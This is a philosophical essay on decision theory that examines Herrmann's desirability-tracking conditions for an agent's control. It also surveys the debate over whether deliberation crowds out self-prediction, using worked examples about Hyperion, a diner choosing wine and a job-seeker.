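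The first clause requires one option to be strictly better than the others. Suppose Hyperion could flee east or west and will never have any reason to prefer one to the other. No evidence would make fleeing east better than fleeing west, so the set of options "fight", "flee east" and "flee west" fails the test, although the set "fight" and "flee" passes. Herrmann accepts this because he links control to rational deliberation, which doesn't influence how Hyperion breaks a tie. But we would normally say that someone who picks one of two identical boxes of cereal controls which one she takes.

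### Trying

Complete control is a special case. Jeffrey had already generalised learning to cover uncertain observations, such as a glimpse of a bird in poor light that raises someone's credence that it is a hawk from 0.5 to 0.7. He noticed that acts can work the same way. In a **probabilistic act**, the agent's decision changes the probabilities of two or more propositions without making any of them certain. When there are two propositions, one good and one bad, Jeffrey calls this **trying** to make the good one true. If trying would bring its probability very close to 1, we can say that the agent believes making it true is in her power.

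Herrmann looks for a sign of this weaker kind of control. For two options, **weak desirability tracking** keeps the first clause of the strong condition and replaces the second with

P(A | L(E)) > P(A | E).

The comparison is with P(A | E), not P(A), because E might make A more likely without any help from the agent. For example, if Hyperion's horses tend to bolt when Artemis is near, he is more likely to flee if she joins, even if he doesn't know that she will. The comparison tests whether *learning* that she will join makes him even more likely to flee.

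Suppose that whatever Hyperion decides, there is a 0.1 chance that he does the opposite. If Artemis joins, the probability that he flees is 0.74. If Phoebe tells him that Artemis will join, it rises to 0.9. The probability that he fights is 0.58 overall and 0.9 if he learns nothing. So there is a suitable learning event for each option.

As Herrmann states it, however, the weak condition also forbids any learning event that satisfies the first clause for some option but not the second. This rules out Hyperion. If Artemis stays away, fighting is better than fleeing, and he fights with probability 0.9. If Phoebe tells him that Artemis will stay away, he still fights with probability 0.9, because he would have tried to fight anyway. We can fix this by requiring only that learning E never makes the best option less likely, and that for each option some learning event makes it more likely.

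With three or more options, we need another clause. Suppose that Hyperion can also surrender, which is worth −500, and that he learns Artemis will join.

| Option | Value if Artemis joins | Probability if she joins | Probability if he learns that she joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flee | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Fight | −50 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Surrender | −500 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

He is more likely to take the best option but also more likely to take the worst, and his expected value falls from −42.5 to −105. Herrmann therefore adds that learning E mustn't raise the probability of any option except the best.

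### Keeping other effects out

Learning something can affect an agent in ways unrelated to the decision at hand. Phoebe might charge a fee for her answer, or Hyperion might use what she tells him in a later battle. To isolate his control over whether he fights, we need to separate these effects from the answer's effect on his choice.

Jeffrey's account of uncertain observation has a condition, called **rigidity**, that does this for learning. When the glimpse of the bird changes someone's credence that it is a hawk, her credences *given* that it is a hawk stay the same. We can't apply rigidity to acts by requiring that learning E change no probabilities once we hold E and the chosen option fixed, because learning E always changes the probability of L(E) itself. Herrmann considers three alternatives.

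- **Rigidity for a limited set of propositions.** We could follow Hild and apply the condition only to propositions that aren't about the agent's own beliefs or evidence.
- **Value rigidity.** We could require that U(A | E) = U(A | L(E)) for every option A. Learning E then has no costs or benefits except through this choice. Skyrms makes a similar assumption when he proves that free information is valuable.
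- **No costs.** We could require only that U(A | E) ≤ U(A | L(E)), which allows the information to be useful later.

The second alternative leads to **surgical weak desirability tracking**. Its formal statement applies value rigidity only to the option that E makes best, whereas Herrmann's explanation applies it to every option. The formal statement also ends by forbidding cases in which the second clause both holds and fails, but it was presumably meant to forbid cases in which the first two clauses hold and value rigidity fails.

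It matters whether value rigidity covers every option. Suppose that Hyperion again does the opposite of what he decides one time in ten, but that fighting after a warning is now worth −1000, perhaps because the other titans would never forgive him. A warning still makes him more likely to flee, and fleeing is still worth 0. But "Artemis joins" is now worth −89, and "Phoebe tells me that Artemis joins" is worth −100. The warning makes him worse off even though he responds to it in the right way.

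Herrmann uses the conditions as diagnostic tests, and doesn't think an agent must satisfy any particular version of rigidity. If weak tracking holds and rigidity fails, he infers that the agent is also deliberating about something else, or that her learning is correlated with something she cares about in a way that doesn't pass through her deliberation.

Neither explanation fits the original Hyperion, because he is making only one decision and Phoebe charges nothing. But fighting is worth 75 before he hears from her and 25 if she is silent, so value rigidity fails when E is T. It fails *because* of his deliberation: he will flee if she warns him, so fighting is very good news before he hears from her.

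### Is it better to be told?

Herrmann's most general condition is for an agent who can't say how she exercises control. A skilled rider might expect to do better after walking the course, without knowing which of her movements will change. He models this on what Skyrms calls black-box learning, in which someone expects her credences to change but can't describe the evidence that will change them. A learning experience is **blackbox desirability promoting** if

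U(L(E)) > U(E)

for every E that the agent might learn. In other words, learning E is always better news than E itself. Herrmann says that all his other conditions satisfy this one, because an agent who learns E becomes more likely to take the best option given E.

The original Hyperion, who always does what he decides to do, satisfies strong desirability tracking. But he satisfies the blackbox condition for only one of the three things he might learn.

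| E | U(E) | U(L(E)) |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis joins | −10 | 0 |
| Artemis stays away | 100 | 100 |
| T (he learns nothing) | 45 | 25 |

The first row works as Herrmann intends. If Artemis joins, there is a 0.2 chance that Hyperion fights anyway and loses 50. A warning removes that chance, so it is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10.

In the second row, he would have fought whether or not Phoebe answered, so the strict inequality fails. An easy fix is to require only that U(L(E)) be at least as high as U(E).

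The last row is a more serious problem. If fighting were still worth 75 when Phoebe was silent, the rise in its probability from 0.6 to 1 would add 0.4 × 75 = 30 to Hyperion's expected value. But the value of fighting also falls from 75 to 25, which takes away 50, so Hyperion's expected value drops by 20, from 45 to 25.

Herrmann's reasoning does work if we assume value rigidity for *every* option. In that case,

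U(L(E)) − U(E) = Σ [P(A | L(E)) − P(A | E)] · U(A | E),

where the sum runs over the options. If learning E moves probability to the best option and away from the others, the sum must be positive. Neither strong nor weak tracking includes this assumption, though, so neither implies the blackbox condition.

Leaving out the case in which the agent learns nothing doesn't solve the problem, because E can be true in worlds where the agent learns something more useful than E. These worlds raise the value of E but not the value of learning only E. Suppose Phoebe always mentions the weather, which makes no difference to the battle. If she says that it will be fine and doesn't mention Artemis, Hyperion has learned something but is no better off than if she had said nothing. "It will be fine" is worth 45, but learning only that it will be fine is worth 25.

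According to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. Without Phoebe, Hyperion would fight and expect a utility of 25. With her help he expects 45, because she has a 0.4 chance of saving him from a loss of 50. Her silence is no evidence about Artemis, so it leaves him where he would be if he had never asked. Given Good's theorem, we would therefore expect U(T) to be at least as high as U(L(T)), but the blackbox condition requires the opposite when E is T.

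A better condition would compare learning E with E being true when the agent learns nothing. If Phoebe tells Hyperion that Artemis will join, he gets 0. If Artemis joins and Phoebe is silent, he gets −50. If Artemis stays away, he gets 100 whether or not Phoebe tells him. Learning E is never worse than not learning it, and it is better whenever it changes what he does. His algebra already contains all of these propositions. But the comparison requires some chance that he will learn nothing, and it would be misleading if Phoebe tended to keep quiet when the news was bad.

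It would also fail in some cases where Good's theorem fails. London and Mohseni list several assumptions behind the theorem, including that the information is free and that the agent's acts don't affect the relevant states. They also cite the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed that acquiring information can reduce welfare because of how other people respond. For example, Artemis might be certain to join if she heard that Hyperion had consulted Phoebe. If Hyperion knew this, he would flee after consulting Phoebe and get 0, but he could expect 25 if he didn't consult her. He would still control whether he fought, so an agent can have control without benefiting from the chance to learn.

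Herrmann doesn't appear to have published a revised version of these conditions. PhilSci Archive's *Items where Author is "Herrmann, Daniel A."* listed two papers in December 2025, and neither title concerns control. The latest post on Herrmann's LessWrong profile in April 2026 was about why the human sciences are hard.

### Control without tracking

Herrmann leaves open whether desirability tracking is sufficient for control or only necessary, though he treats it as sufficient in the rest of his dissertation. Two variations on the example suggest that the strong condition, as he states it, isn't even necessary.

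In one, Phoebe always answers. "Artemis joins" and "Phoebe tells me that Artemis joins" are then true in the same worlds, and Hyperion flees in all of them. "I fight and Artemis joins" becomes impossible, so it has no desirability to compare with that of fleeing, and the first clause can't hold. Hyperion has as much control as before and better information, but he fails the test. He also fails the weak version, because if E and learning E always go together, learning E can't make an option more likely than E does.

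If we tried to save the strong condition by letting an option count as best when it is the only one possible given E, we would also give Hyperion control over whether Artemis joins, provided Phoebe always answers. Given that Artemis joins, "Artemis joins" is the only possibility, and Hyperion is certain of it when he learns it. The same is true of "Artemis stays away".

In the other variation, Phoebe is sometimes silent again, but fighting both gods is worth −150. If she says nothing, Hyperion can now expect −25 from fighting, so he should flee. He will fight only if she tells him that Artemis will stay away, so the news that he fights has a desirability of 100, while the news that he flees has a desirability of 0. So when E is T, fighting is best according to the first clause, but Hyperion flees if he learns nothing. He fails the test because he makes the right decision; if he wrongly fought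 when Phoebe was silent, fighting would have a desirability of about 58 and he would pass.

The first clause causes this problem because it evaluates fighting partly by worlds in which Phoebe has spoken. *Deference and Decision*, a forthcoming paper listed on PhilPeople, considers a principle that would forbid this: you should never use the value of events inconsistent with your evidence to assess what to do. Once Phoebe has stayed silent, Hyperion's evidence rules out the worlds in which she tells him that Artemis will stay away.

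The obvious repair, replacing U(A | E) with U(A | L(E)) in the first clause, works if Hyperion sometimes does the opposite of what he decides. Fighting after Phoebe's silence then has positive probability and a desirability of −25. The repair fails if he has complete control, because he is then certain to flee when she is silent, so the desirability of fighting in that case is undefined.

### Tracking without control

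The blackbox condition isn't sufficient for control. As Herrmann points out, someone might simply like knowing things. An astronomer who enjoys learning about eclipses would rather learn that there will be one than have it happen without her knowledge, but she doesn't think she controls eclipses.

Strong tracking is harder to satisfy by accident, but still possible. Suppose Hyperion is tied up in his chariot, and his driver decides where they go. The driver has the same aims as Hyperion and hears everything Phoebe says. He flees if Artemis is going to join and fights if Phoebe is silent or says Artemis will stay away. Hyperion's credences and desirabilities about the battle are the same as in the original example, so "we fight" and "we flee" pass the test even though Hyperion isn't controlling anything.

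We might say that Hyperion and his driver together form a single agent, or that Hyperion acts through the driver. This would be plausible if the driver were following Hyperion's orders, but not if the driver himself is listening to Phoebe. A rich model of Hyperion would include his belief that the driver decides, but the test doesn't use that belief.

Herrmann discusses two possible additions to the tracking conditions. One comes from Frank Ramsey's 1929 remark that, from our own point of view, "what we do affects only the probability of the future". On this view, often called the **Ramsey thesis**, a deliberating agent doesn't treat her present choice as evidence about the past. The added condition would require her credences about her options to be independent of all past events.

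This is difficult to combine with desirability tracking. By the time Hyperion flees, Phoebe's warning is in the past. His credence that she will warn him is 0.4, but conditional on his fleeing it is 1. Tracking requires a connection of this kind between what he learns and what he does. We could apply the Ramsey thesis only after he has heard from Phoebe, but if he has complete control, he is by then certain what he will do. An option with probability 1 is independent of everything, so the extra requirement would be trivially satisfied and wouldn't exclude the case of the driver. Herrmann rejects the addition as far too restrictive and refers to arguments by Arif Ahmed against the thesis itself. He regards the thesis as an early attempt to bring causal reasoning into decision-making.

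The other addition makes the causal reasoning explicit. Causal decision theorists use a **causal probability**, written P(S\A), which measures how probable S would be if A were brought about. They use it to calculate the expected utility of an act:

CEU(A) = Σ P(S\A) · u(A and S).

Herrmann suggests replacing the conditional probabilities in his tests with causal ones. He favours an **imaging**-based version that Joyce developed for Jeffrey's framework. In imaging, we suppose that A is true by moving the probability of each world where A is false to the most similar worlds where A is true.

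This would help with the driver. If Hyperion alone had heard the warning, the driver would have carried on as before, so Hyperion's learning doesn't cause the driver to flee. But if the driver couldn't hear Phoebe and reacted to the look on Hyperion's face, Hyperion's learning would cause the driver to flee, even if Hyperion didn't intend to communicate anything. Causal probability can establish that what he learns affects what happens, but not that it does so through his decision.

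Herrmann leaves open whether the desirabilities in his tests should also be causal. The version in which fighting both gods is worth −150 gives a reason to think they should. Whether Hyperion fights has no effect on whether Artemis joins, so the causal value of fighting is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−150) = −25. Fleeing is then the best option if he learns nothing, and fleeing is what he does. However, the calculation uses worlds in which he fights both gods. If he is certain he would never do that, his algebra contains no such worlds. He would have to give the possibility some credence, however small, before he could work out that it was a bad idea.

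## Can she predict what she will do while she is deciding?

While Hyperion waits to hear from Phoebe, his credence that he will fight is 0.6. Richness requires such credences, and Herrmann's tests for control depend on them. But some philosophers think that an agent who is still deciding whether to do something can't rationally have a credence that she will do it. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view was "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) concludes that Jeffrey's theory is unacceptable as a logic of decision, because it assigns a probability to every proposition in a single algebra, including propositions about the agent's present options.

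Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes two versions of the view in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* The **weak thesis** is that a deliberating agent doesn't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. The **strong thesis** is that she doesn't give them probabilities at all. Only the strong thesis conflicts with richness, but Levi uses a form of the weak thesis to argue for the strong one.

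### The cost of leaving act probabilities out

Suppose a woman has job offers from a northern and a southern university. She will go north unless the southern dean raises her salary, and she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that he will. On Monday, before she starts to deliberate, her credence that she will go south is 0.3. If the strong thesis is right, she has no such credence on Tuesday, while she is weighing the offers, but has one again on Wednesday, after she has made up her mind.

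Hájek (2016) objects in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that no evidence accounts for these changes. Bayesians expect credences to change in response to what an agent learns, and on Tuesday she has learned nothing new about where she will go. He also thinks it is natural for her credence to change while she deliberates. If the dean phones on Tuesday to offer another $10,000, she should become more confident that she will go south, even if she still has other things to consider.

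In another of Hájek's cases, you know a lot about an agent's options, values and habits, and you have credences about what she will choose. Then you discover that the agent is you. It would be odd if this discovery made your credences disappear.

The gap also spreads to other propositions. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if he goes to Iraq. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.9 chance that she will worry if he goes to Iraq and a 0.1 chance if he goes to Italy. If his overall credence that she will worry is 0.3, then his credence x that he will go to Iraq must satisfy

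0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.3,

so x = 1/4. To avoid having a credence about his own choice, he has to avoid having one about his wife's worrying. Rabinowicz notes that Spohn and Levi both accept this extension of the thesis. It is costly for a model that aims at richness, because a deliberating agent tends to think hardest about the things that depend on her choice.

Levi denies that the restriction puts acts in a separate category of being, and thinks Jeffrey misread Savage. Acts, states and consequences can all be propositions, and the same proposition may be an act in one decision problem and a state in another. Savage's theory only limits which of them receive probabilities in a given problem. This is a fair defence of Savage against the charge of bad metaphysics, but it still leaves the agent without probabilities for the acts she is choosing between.

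Rabinowicz describes a milder reading of the strong thesis, in which one part of the mind predicts and another chooses. The woman could then keep her credence of 0.3 as long as it stayed out of the part that chooses, which would explain how it lasts until Wednesday. But a rich model has to represent the whole agent, so it would still include the credence.

### Bets on one's own choice

Spohn and Levi both argue from a link between credences and bets. Normally, if an agent is equally willing to buy or sell a bet that costs 90 and pays 200, her **betting rate** is 90/200 = 0.45, and we can take this to be her credence.

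To see Spohn's argument, suppose a diner is choosing between white wine (A) and red (B), with U(A) = 2 and U(B) = 5. Someone offers her a bet that she will order white, with the price and payout measured in the same units as her desirabilities. If she takes the bet and orders white, she gets 2 plus the net gain, which is the payout minus the price. This is better than ordering red without the bet if the net gain is more than 3.

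| Price | Payout | Price ÷ payout | Net gain | Does she take the bet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.67 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 2 | No |
| 90 | 95 | 0.95 | 5 | Yes |

She accepts one bet, refuses another at the same odds, and accepts a third at much worse odds. Only the net gain matters to her, so she has no betting rate for ordering white. Spohn concludes that she has no credence in it either.

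Levi's argument uses a bet on the option she prefers. Suppose a bet on red pays 10 and also costs 10. She now has four options:

- Red with the bet is worth 5 + 10 − 10 = 5.
- Red without the bet is worth 5.
- White with the bet is worth 2 − 10 = −8.
- White without the bet is worth 2.

She loses nothing by taking the bet and ordering red, even though the bet costs as much as it pays, so her betting rate for red is 1. If betting rates are credences, she is certain that she will order red, and her credence in ordering white is 0.

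Rabinowicz and Hájek reply that we shouldn't identify credences with betting rates when offering the bet changes the credence it is supposed to measure. The diner is unlikely to order white before anyone offers her a bet, but she probably will once she can gain 5 by ordering it. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would expect to be awake at 5 a.m.

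Spohn's argument also seems to prove too much. If someone offers the diner a bet today on what she will drink next Tuesday, the offer will affect what she drinks then. By the same reasoning, she would have no credences about her future choices, but Levi and others who accept the strong thesis allow her those. Rabinowicz considers a way out, which is to imagine she forgets each bet as soon as she makes it. A bet on next Tuesday's wine would then give her no motive to order anything in particular. A defender of the strong thesis could add that this doesn't help with a present choice, because she has no time to forget a bet she makes while ordering.

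Rabinowicz then constructs a bet that could measure the diner's credence in a present choice. She agrees to a price and a payout, and the other party decides whether she buys or sells the bet. Suppose her credence that she will order white is 0.3 and the bet pays 10 if she does, so that it is worth 3 to her. She would expect to lose 1 if she had to buy at a price of 4 or sell at a price of 2. If she has no idea which she will have to do, and judges the agreement by its worst case, she will accept only a price of 3. The agreement gives her no reason to prefer either wine, because she doesn't know which side of the bet she will be on. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so ignorant, so the bet isn't a practical way to measure act probabilities, but it does show how they could be connected to behaviour.

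He also objects to a step in Levi's argument. The diner's willingness to order red and take the bet together doesn't imply that she would take the bet on its own. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if she might fail to swerve. Levi replies that his agent has no such doubts, because ordering red and taking the bet is a single option under her control. If we consider the bet on its own, he says, we are no longer considering someone deliberating about what to order.

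Levi seems to be right about the case he describes, but Joyce's reply applies to that case. An agent who chooses the wine and the bet together has finished deliberating, so she is certain what she will do. Her credence may have been quite different a minute earlier. Herrmann combines this with the point about measurement. An agent who is offered a bet learns something relevant to her decision, just as the woman with two job offers does when the dean phones. Beforehand, the agent can be unsure whether she will be offered the bet and therefore unsure what she will do.

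In his reply to Rabinowicz, Levi says that he always meant his argument to be conditional on the link between credences and betting rates. He claims that act probabilities are "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, meaning that they may accompany it but don't contribute to it. He doesn't claim that they are incoherent.

### What act probabilities are for

Spohn had already argued that act probabilities have no use. An agent judges each option by what she thinks it would lead to and chooses the one she likes best, however likely she was to choose it. If act probabilities don't affect her choice, Spohn sees no reason to include them in a model of how she chooses.

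This is true in Savage's theory and nearly true in Jeffrey's. In the earlier bet on a die, the desirability of betting didn't depend on how likely the agent was to bet. Jeffrey's formula divides by the probability of the act, but Herrmann concedes that this is an "underwhelming" role. Rabinowicz adds that even evidential decision theory could do without act probabilities if we let the agent have conditional credences, such as her credence in good health given that she buys insurance, without a credence that she will buy it. We would then have to weaken the conditions that Jeffrey and Bolker place on her preferences.

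But Spohn would need to show that act probabilities do some harm, since the agent often has them before she starts to deliberate. Rabinowicz thinks they may even be useful. If an option looks unattractive and she is unlikely to take it, she can spend less time thinking about it.

An agent's credences about what she will do may also affect her deliberation. In a well-known example, a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who is very good at predicting him, is waiting in one of the two. As he leans towards Damascus, he becomes more confident that Death is there, which makes Aleppo more attractive. As he then leans towards Aleppo, Damascus becomes more attractive again. This instability is hard to describe without credences about where he will go.

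Skyrms developed a general theory of deliberation along these lines, which Hájek cites in defence of act probabilities. The agent starts with a credence in each option and uses them to calculate how good each option is. She raises her credence in any option that is better than her present mixture of inclinations, then repeats the process until her credences settle. Herrmann points out that Skyrms's agent follows a simple rule for making up her mind and is Bayesian only in a loose sense, so Spohn might not accept her as a counterexample.

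Joyce gives act probabilities a different job. He thinks that we need them to explain what it is for an agent to regard an act as being under her control. Let dA be the proposition that her deliberation will end in a decision to do A. Joyce's **efficacy** condition is

P(A\dA) = 1.

The backslash again marks a causal probability, so the condition is that she is certain that deciding to do A would make her do it. "I go to the gym this afternoon" may satisfy it, but "I go every week for a year" probably doesn't.

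Efficacy uses causal probability because the ordinary conditional probability P(A | dA) can be 1 even when A isn't under the agent's control. In the earlier example, Hyperion is tied up in his chariot while the driver listens to Phoebe. Suppose Hyperion still makes up his mind what to do, and his decision always matches what the driver does. Then his credence that they will flee, given that he decides to flee, is 1. But if something made him decide to flee, the driver would carry on as before, so the causal probability of fleeing is only 0.4. Efficacy therefore correctly implies that fleeing isn't under Hyperion's control.

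An agent who considers whether her decisions will be effective has credences about what she will decide, and these give her credences about her acts. If she is 70% confident that she will decide to go to the gym and 30% confident that she will decide not to, and she thinks she would carry out either decision, then she is 70% confident that she will go. Joyce therefore says that anyone who wants to explain rational agency needs act probabilities. They help explain what causes her to act, but he agrees with Spohn that they don't make the act rational.

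Spohn can accept much of this. A model used only to advise someone on which wine to order may not need her credence that she will order a particular one. But a model of an agent who sees herself as making decisions does need her credences about those decisions, and subjective naturalism requires a model of this kind. Herrmann's tests for control also need these credences.

### If she knows that she will choose well

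Herrmann considers Levi's argument from vacuity the strongest argument against act probabilities. Joyce states it with two premises:

1. If an agent assigns probabilities to her present options, rationality requires her to give probability zero to any option that isn't among the best.
2. Once she gives an option probability zero, she no longer regards it as available.

It follows that the best options are the only ones she regards as available. The diner is certain that she won't order white, so red is her only option. The rule "choose the best option" is then vacuous, because it has nothing to rule out. Levi thinks an agent uses principles of rationality to criticise her own choices, so they must sometimes rule out something she could do. He therefore gives up act probabilities to keep the principles.

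Levi supports the first premise with his argument about bets, but Frederic Schick reached a similar conclusion without them. Suppose the diner is certain of the following:

- Her options are red and white.
- Red is better, given her beliefs and desires.
- She will choose the better option.
- Her choice will be effective.

If she also won't change her mind about any of this before she chooses, she is committed to believing that she will order red, so she has nothing left to decide. This doesn't depend on her thinking of herself as rational. She would be in the same position if she were certain that she always orders the second-cheapest wine and knew which wine that was.

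Jeffrey and Skyrms both recognised the problem. Skyrms wrote that decision theory has to "walk a tightrope between too much self-knowledge and too little". An agent with too little can't use what she knows about her own beliefs and desires, while one with too much already knows what she will do.

Hájek offers several replies. If two options are equally good, the agent's principles rule out neither, and she may still have to choose between them. She could decide by tossing a coin, and would then have a credence of one half that she will take each option. Herrmann answers that it would be a disappointing conclusion if we could choose only when the choice didn't matter.

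Hájek also points out that a rational agent needn't be certain that she is rational, or that she will still be rational when she chooses. This reply seems especially good for an agent who regards herself as part of the world, because she should expect to make mistakes. She could then always give white a small positive probability. But a 1% chance that she will say "white" by accident doesn't mean she is still considering white. Similarly, on Herrmann's account, a decision can be over before any option reaches probability 1, if the agent's credences about what she will do have stopped responding to reasons.

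A better reply is that she may be certain she will choose the best option without knowing which option that is. While she works that out, she can give each option a positive probability. Levi could say that an ideally rational agent would see the answer immediately. But, as Hájek observes, such an agent wouldn't deliberate, so the thesis should be that "rationality crowds out deliberation".

Herrmann accepts this reply for the period before she has worked out what to do. But he thinks Levi was always concerned with what Levi calls the "Moment of Truth", when the agent has taken everything into account and only has to choose.

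### Could she do what she is certain she will not do?

Joyce and Hájek think the diner still has a choice at that moment. Hájek says that you are still able to choose the white wine even when you are certain you will choose the red. They therefore reject the second premise of the vacuity argument, that an option is unavailable if the agent is certain she won't take it.

Joyce defends this by distinguishing two sources of certainty. If the waiter tells the diner that there is no white wine left, she can stop considering it, because she can't control what is in the cellar. But if she is certain that she won't order white only because she has decided on red, she can change her mind. Her decision is her main evidence about what she will order, so changing it would change her evidence. For Joyce, beliefs about one's own immediate acts are self-fulfilling, unlike beliefs about the cellar. Joyce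 (2007) writes in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that "deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions".

Herrmann objects that an agent who is part of nature has no reason to treat the two sources of certainty differently. If she thinks there is any chance that she will change her mind, she shouldn't be certain that she won't order white. If she is certain that she won't change her mind, her power to do so makes no difference to what she expects to happen, because she is certain she will never use it. Herrmann concludes that Joyce and Hájek violate austerity by adding something to her model that goes beyond her own theory of the world. He says that Joyce's proposal comes dangerously close to libertarian free will, the view that people can make free choices that earlier causes don't determine.

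Austerity alone doesn't seem to support this conclusion. It excludes what the agent regards as impossible, and the diner may think that ordering white is possible even though she is certain she won't. "I am able to order white" could be true in every world in her model. The Jeffrey–Bolker algebra can't include "I order white", because it has probability zero, but that follows from strict positivity, as it did with the exact credence of 0.37.

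Herrmann could reply that, for a Bayesian, to regard something as possible simply *is* to give it positive probability. If so, his objection succeeds, but Joyce and Hájek would reject that definition. They disagree with him about whether being certain that you won't do something is the same as being unable to do it, and neither richness nor austerity settles this. (Some decision rules also need a value for options of probability zero, which is a separate difficulty.)

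### Deliberation without a final open choice

Herrmann places his own view on a "ridge" between the two camps. He thinks that philosophers who exclude act probabilities violate richness, and that those who keep them by adding special powers violate austerity. He instead keeps act probabilities without adding the powers, and treats deliberation as a process that happens over time.

On Monday, for example, the woman with two job offers doesn't know whether the dean will raise her salary, so her credence that she will go south is 0.3. It will go to 1 if he raises her salary and to 0 if he refuses. She always has a credence, and it changes only when she learns something. Her Monday credence also satisfies the reflection principle, since 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. While she waits, both options are open in the sense that she might take either, and what she learns will determine which. Once she knows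 everything relevant, only one option is still open.

Jeffrey had suggested something similar. An agent who prefers A, and thinks it is fully in her power, may still give it a probability below 1 because her preferences might change before the time comes to act. If they don't, its probability at that time is 1. Herrmann therefore agrees with Levi about the Moment of Truth, but thinks that what comes before it is enough for agency.

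This fits Huttegger's criticism in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) that rational choice theorists have studied in detail how means relate to ends, but have paid little attention to deliberation as a process of thinking things through.

Herrmann's view is most convincing when the agent is waiting for news. But often we already have all the information we are going to get and just need to think. An ideal reasoner who saw every consequence of her beliefs at once would then have nothing to deliberate about. Herrmann's agent can still deliberate, but only because she falls short of that ideal and can be unsure of a calculation she hasn't finished.

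Another difficulty arises when an agent has evidence that she won't do what she decides to do. In a reply to Hájek, Vavova argues that even if deliberation doesn't crowd out prediction, it complicates it. She uses Berislav Marušić's example of a runner considering a marathon who knows that she may lose her nerve even if she decides to run. The runner will find it hard to respect this evidence and also see the matter as up to her. Herrmann replies that the runner has only weak control over whether she runs the marathon. If she thinks a decision to run would succeed 60% of the time, she can use that figure when she decides whether to try.

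*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) raises a harder case. It considers the claim that if an agent is free to choose, it won't always be possible to predict her choice, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she doesn't choose at random. One example is someone who defies any prediction he sees, including his own. Suppose the diner will order white if her credence that she will do so is below one half, and red otherwise. If she is certain of this policy and always knows her own credences, she can't have a coherent credence that she will order white. A credence below one half would make her certain that she will order it, and any other credence would make her certain that she won't.

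This resembles the earlier puzzle about the proposition S, "my credence in S is below 1/2". We could deny that S exists, but "I order white" is an ordinary proposition that a rich model has to include. The diner must therefore be unsure of her own credences or unsure whether she will stick to her policy. The example gives no general support to the strong thesis, because the trouble comes from her policy of defying predictions, which most people choosing a wine don't have.

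### How much of the dispute is about words?

Liu and Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that much of the disagreement is terminological. If we follow Ramsey and define credences by what an agent is disposed to do, the strong thesis holds. But we can easily extend the model to give her act probabilities too. They think Joyce rejects the thesis because of how he uses words such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief". He holds that a deliberating agent needn't base her beliefs about her present acts on earlier evidence about what she will do. Liu and Price consider this the crowding-out thesis under another name.

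They trace both views to what philosophers call **transparency**. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you normally answer by considering the weather, without examining your own mind. Similarly, when the diner asks herself whether she intends to order red, she considers the merits of the wine rather than looking for evidence about herself, as an observer would.

Hájek reports that Price has also suggested that a deliberating agent can have "muted" act probabilities, which exist but don't guide her decision. This is close to Levi's later position that act probabilities are coherent but useless. Hájek wonders what a muted credence would be if we define credences by what they do, but he welcomes the proposal as a retreat from the strong thesis.

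If muted credences are enough, richness conflicts with little of what defenders of the thesis care about, because richness doesn't require an agent to use all her credences to make her choice. Levi's view still conflicts with Jeffrey's theory, though, because Levi insists that act probabilities, if an agent has them, mustn't enter into the expected values she uses in decisions, while Jeffrey uses them to calculate how desirable an even roll of the die would be. Liu and Price's diagnosis also leaves open the substantial question of whether the diner has a real choice when she knows what she will do.

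### Rational agents and rational automata

Levi writes, "Rational automata can predict their own choices. Rational agents cannot." He distinguishes two uses of the principles of rationality. We can use them from the outside, to explain what someone does or to design a machine that behaves well, and Levi regards this use as a blueprint for a rational automaton. An agent can also use them from the inside, to decide which of her own options to reject. Levi calls someone a "rational agent" only if she can use them this way, and he thinks she gives up this ability if she predicts her own choices.

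Herrmann accepts that his view may leave us as rational automata, and says that naturalism may require this. He may be conceding too much. On Monday, the woman with two job offers can ask what she should do if the dean refuses, and reject the southern job in that event while it is still a real possibility that she will take it. The principle of choosing the best option then helps determine what she does as she learns more. Levi would say that she isn't yet applying the principle to the choice itself, because she doesn't have all the information. His objection works only if self-criticism requires a moment when she has judged an option worse and can still take it.

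We often talk as if there were such moments. Someone who enters a room and finds no money may say she should have entered the other one, which had $100 in it. Herrmann thinks remarks like this are really about the future. Given what she knew, she didn't choose badly, but what she found may help her choose between similar rooms later. Similarly, when we tell a friend she should have made a different move in a board game, we may be pointing out something she overlooked so that she plays better next time.

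This works well for games but less well for blame. If a friend breaks a promise, we may resent what she did even if we are sure she will never be in the same situation again. Spohn's concern with free will begins with blame of this kind. He wants an account of freedom that fits our ideas about human dignity, responsibility and blame, and he doubts we can get one by specifying the right kind of cause for an action.

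Spohn's solution is to separate two perspectives. When we look at ourselves empirically, we can give our acts probabilities and causes like anything else. When we decide, we treat our acts as first causes, which nothing else in the model explains. On this view, leaving the agent's acts out of her probabilities allows her to see herself as free, so the failure of richness is deliberate. Herrmann doesn't share the moral and legal commitments that lead Spohn to this view, and he prefers to speak of control rather than freedom. Herrmann's account may show how an agent can see her deliberation as part of nature, but someone with Spohn's commitments would still want to know how she could deserve blame for the result.

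## How should she treat options she is certain she will not take?

Once the southern dean has refused to raise her salary, the woman with two job offers is certain that she will go north. "I go south" now has probability zero, so it is no longer in her algebra and has no desirability. Losing the option does no harm here, because she compared the two jobs while she might still have taken either. It can do harm if an agent becomes certain before comparing her options properly, or if she has reason to care about a possibility she has ruled out. How much harm depends partly on her decision rule.

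### One framework, two rules

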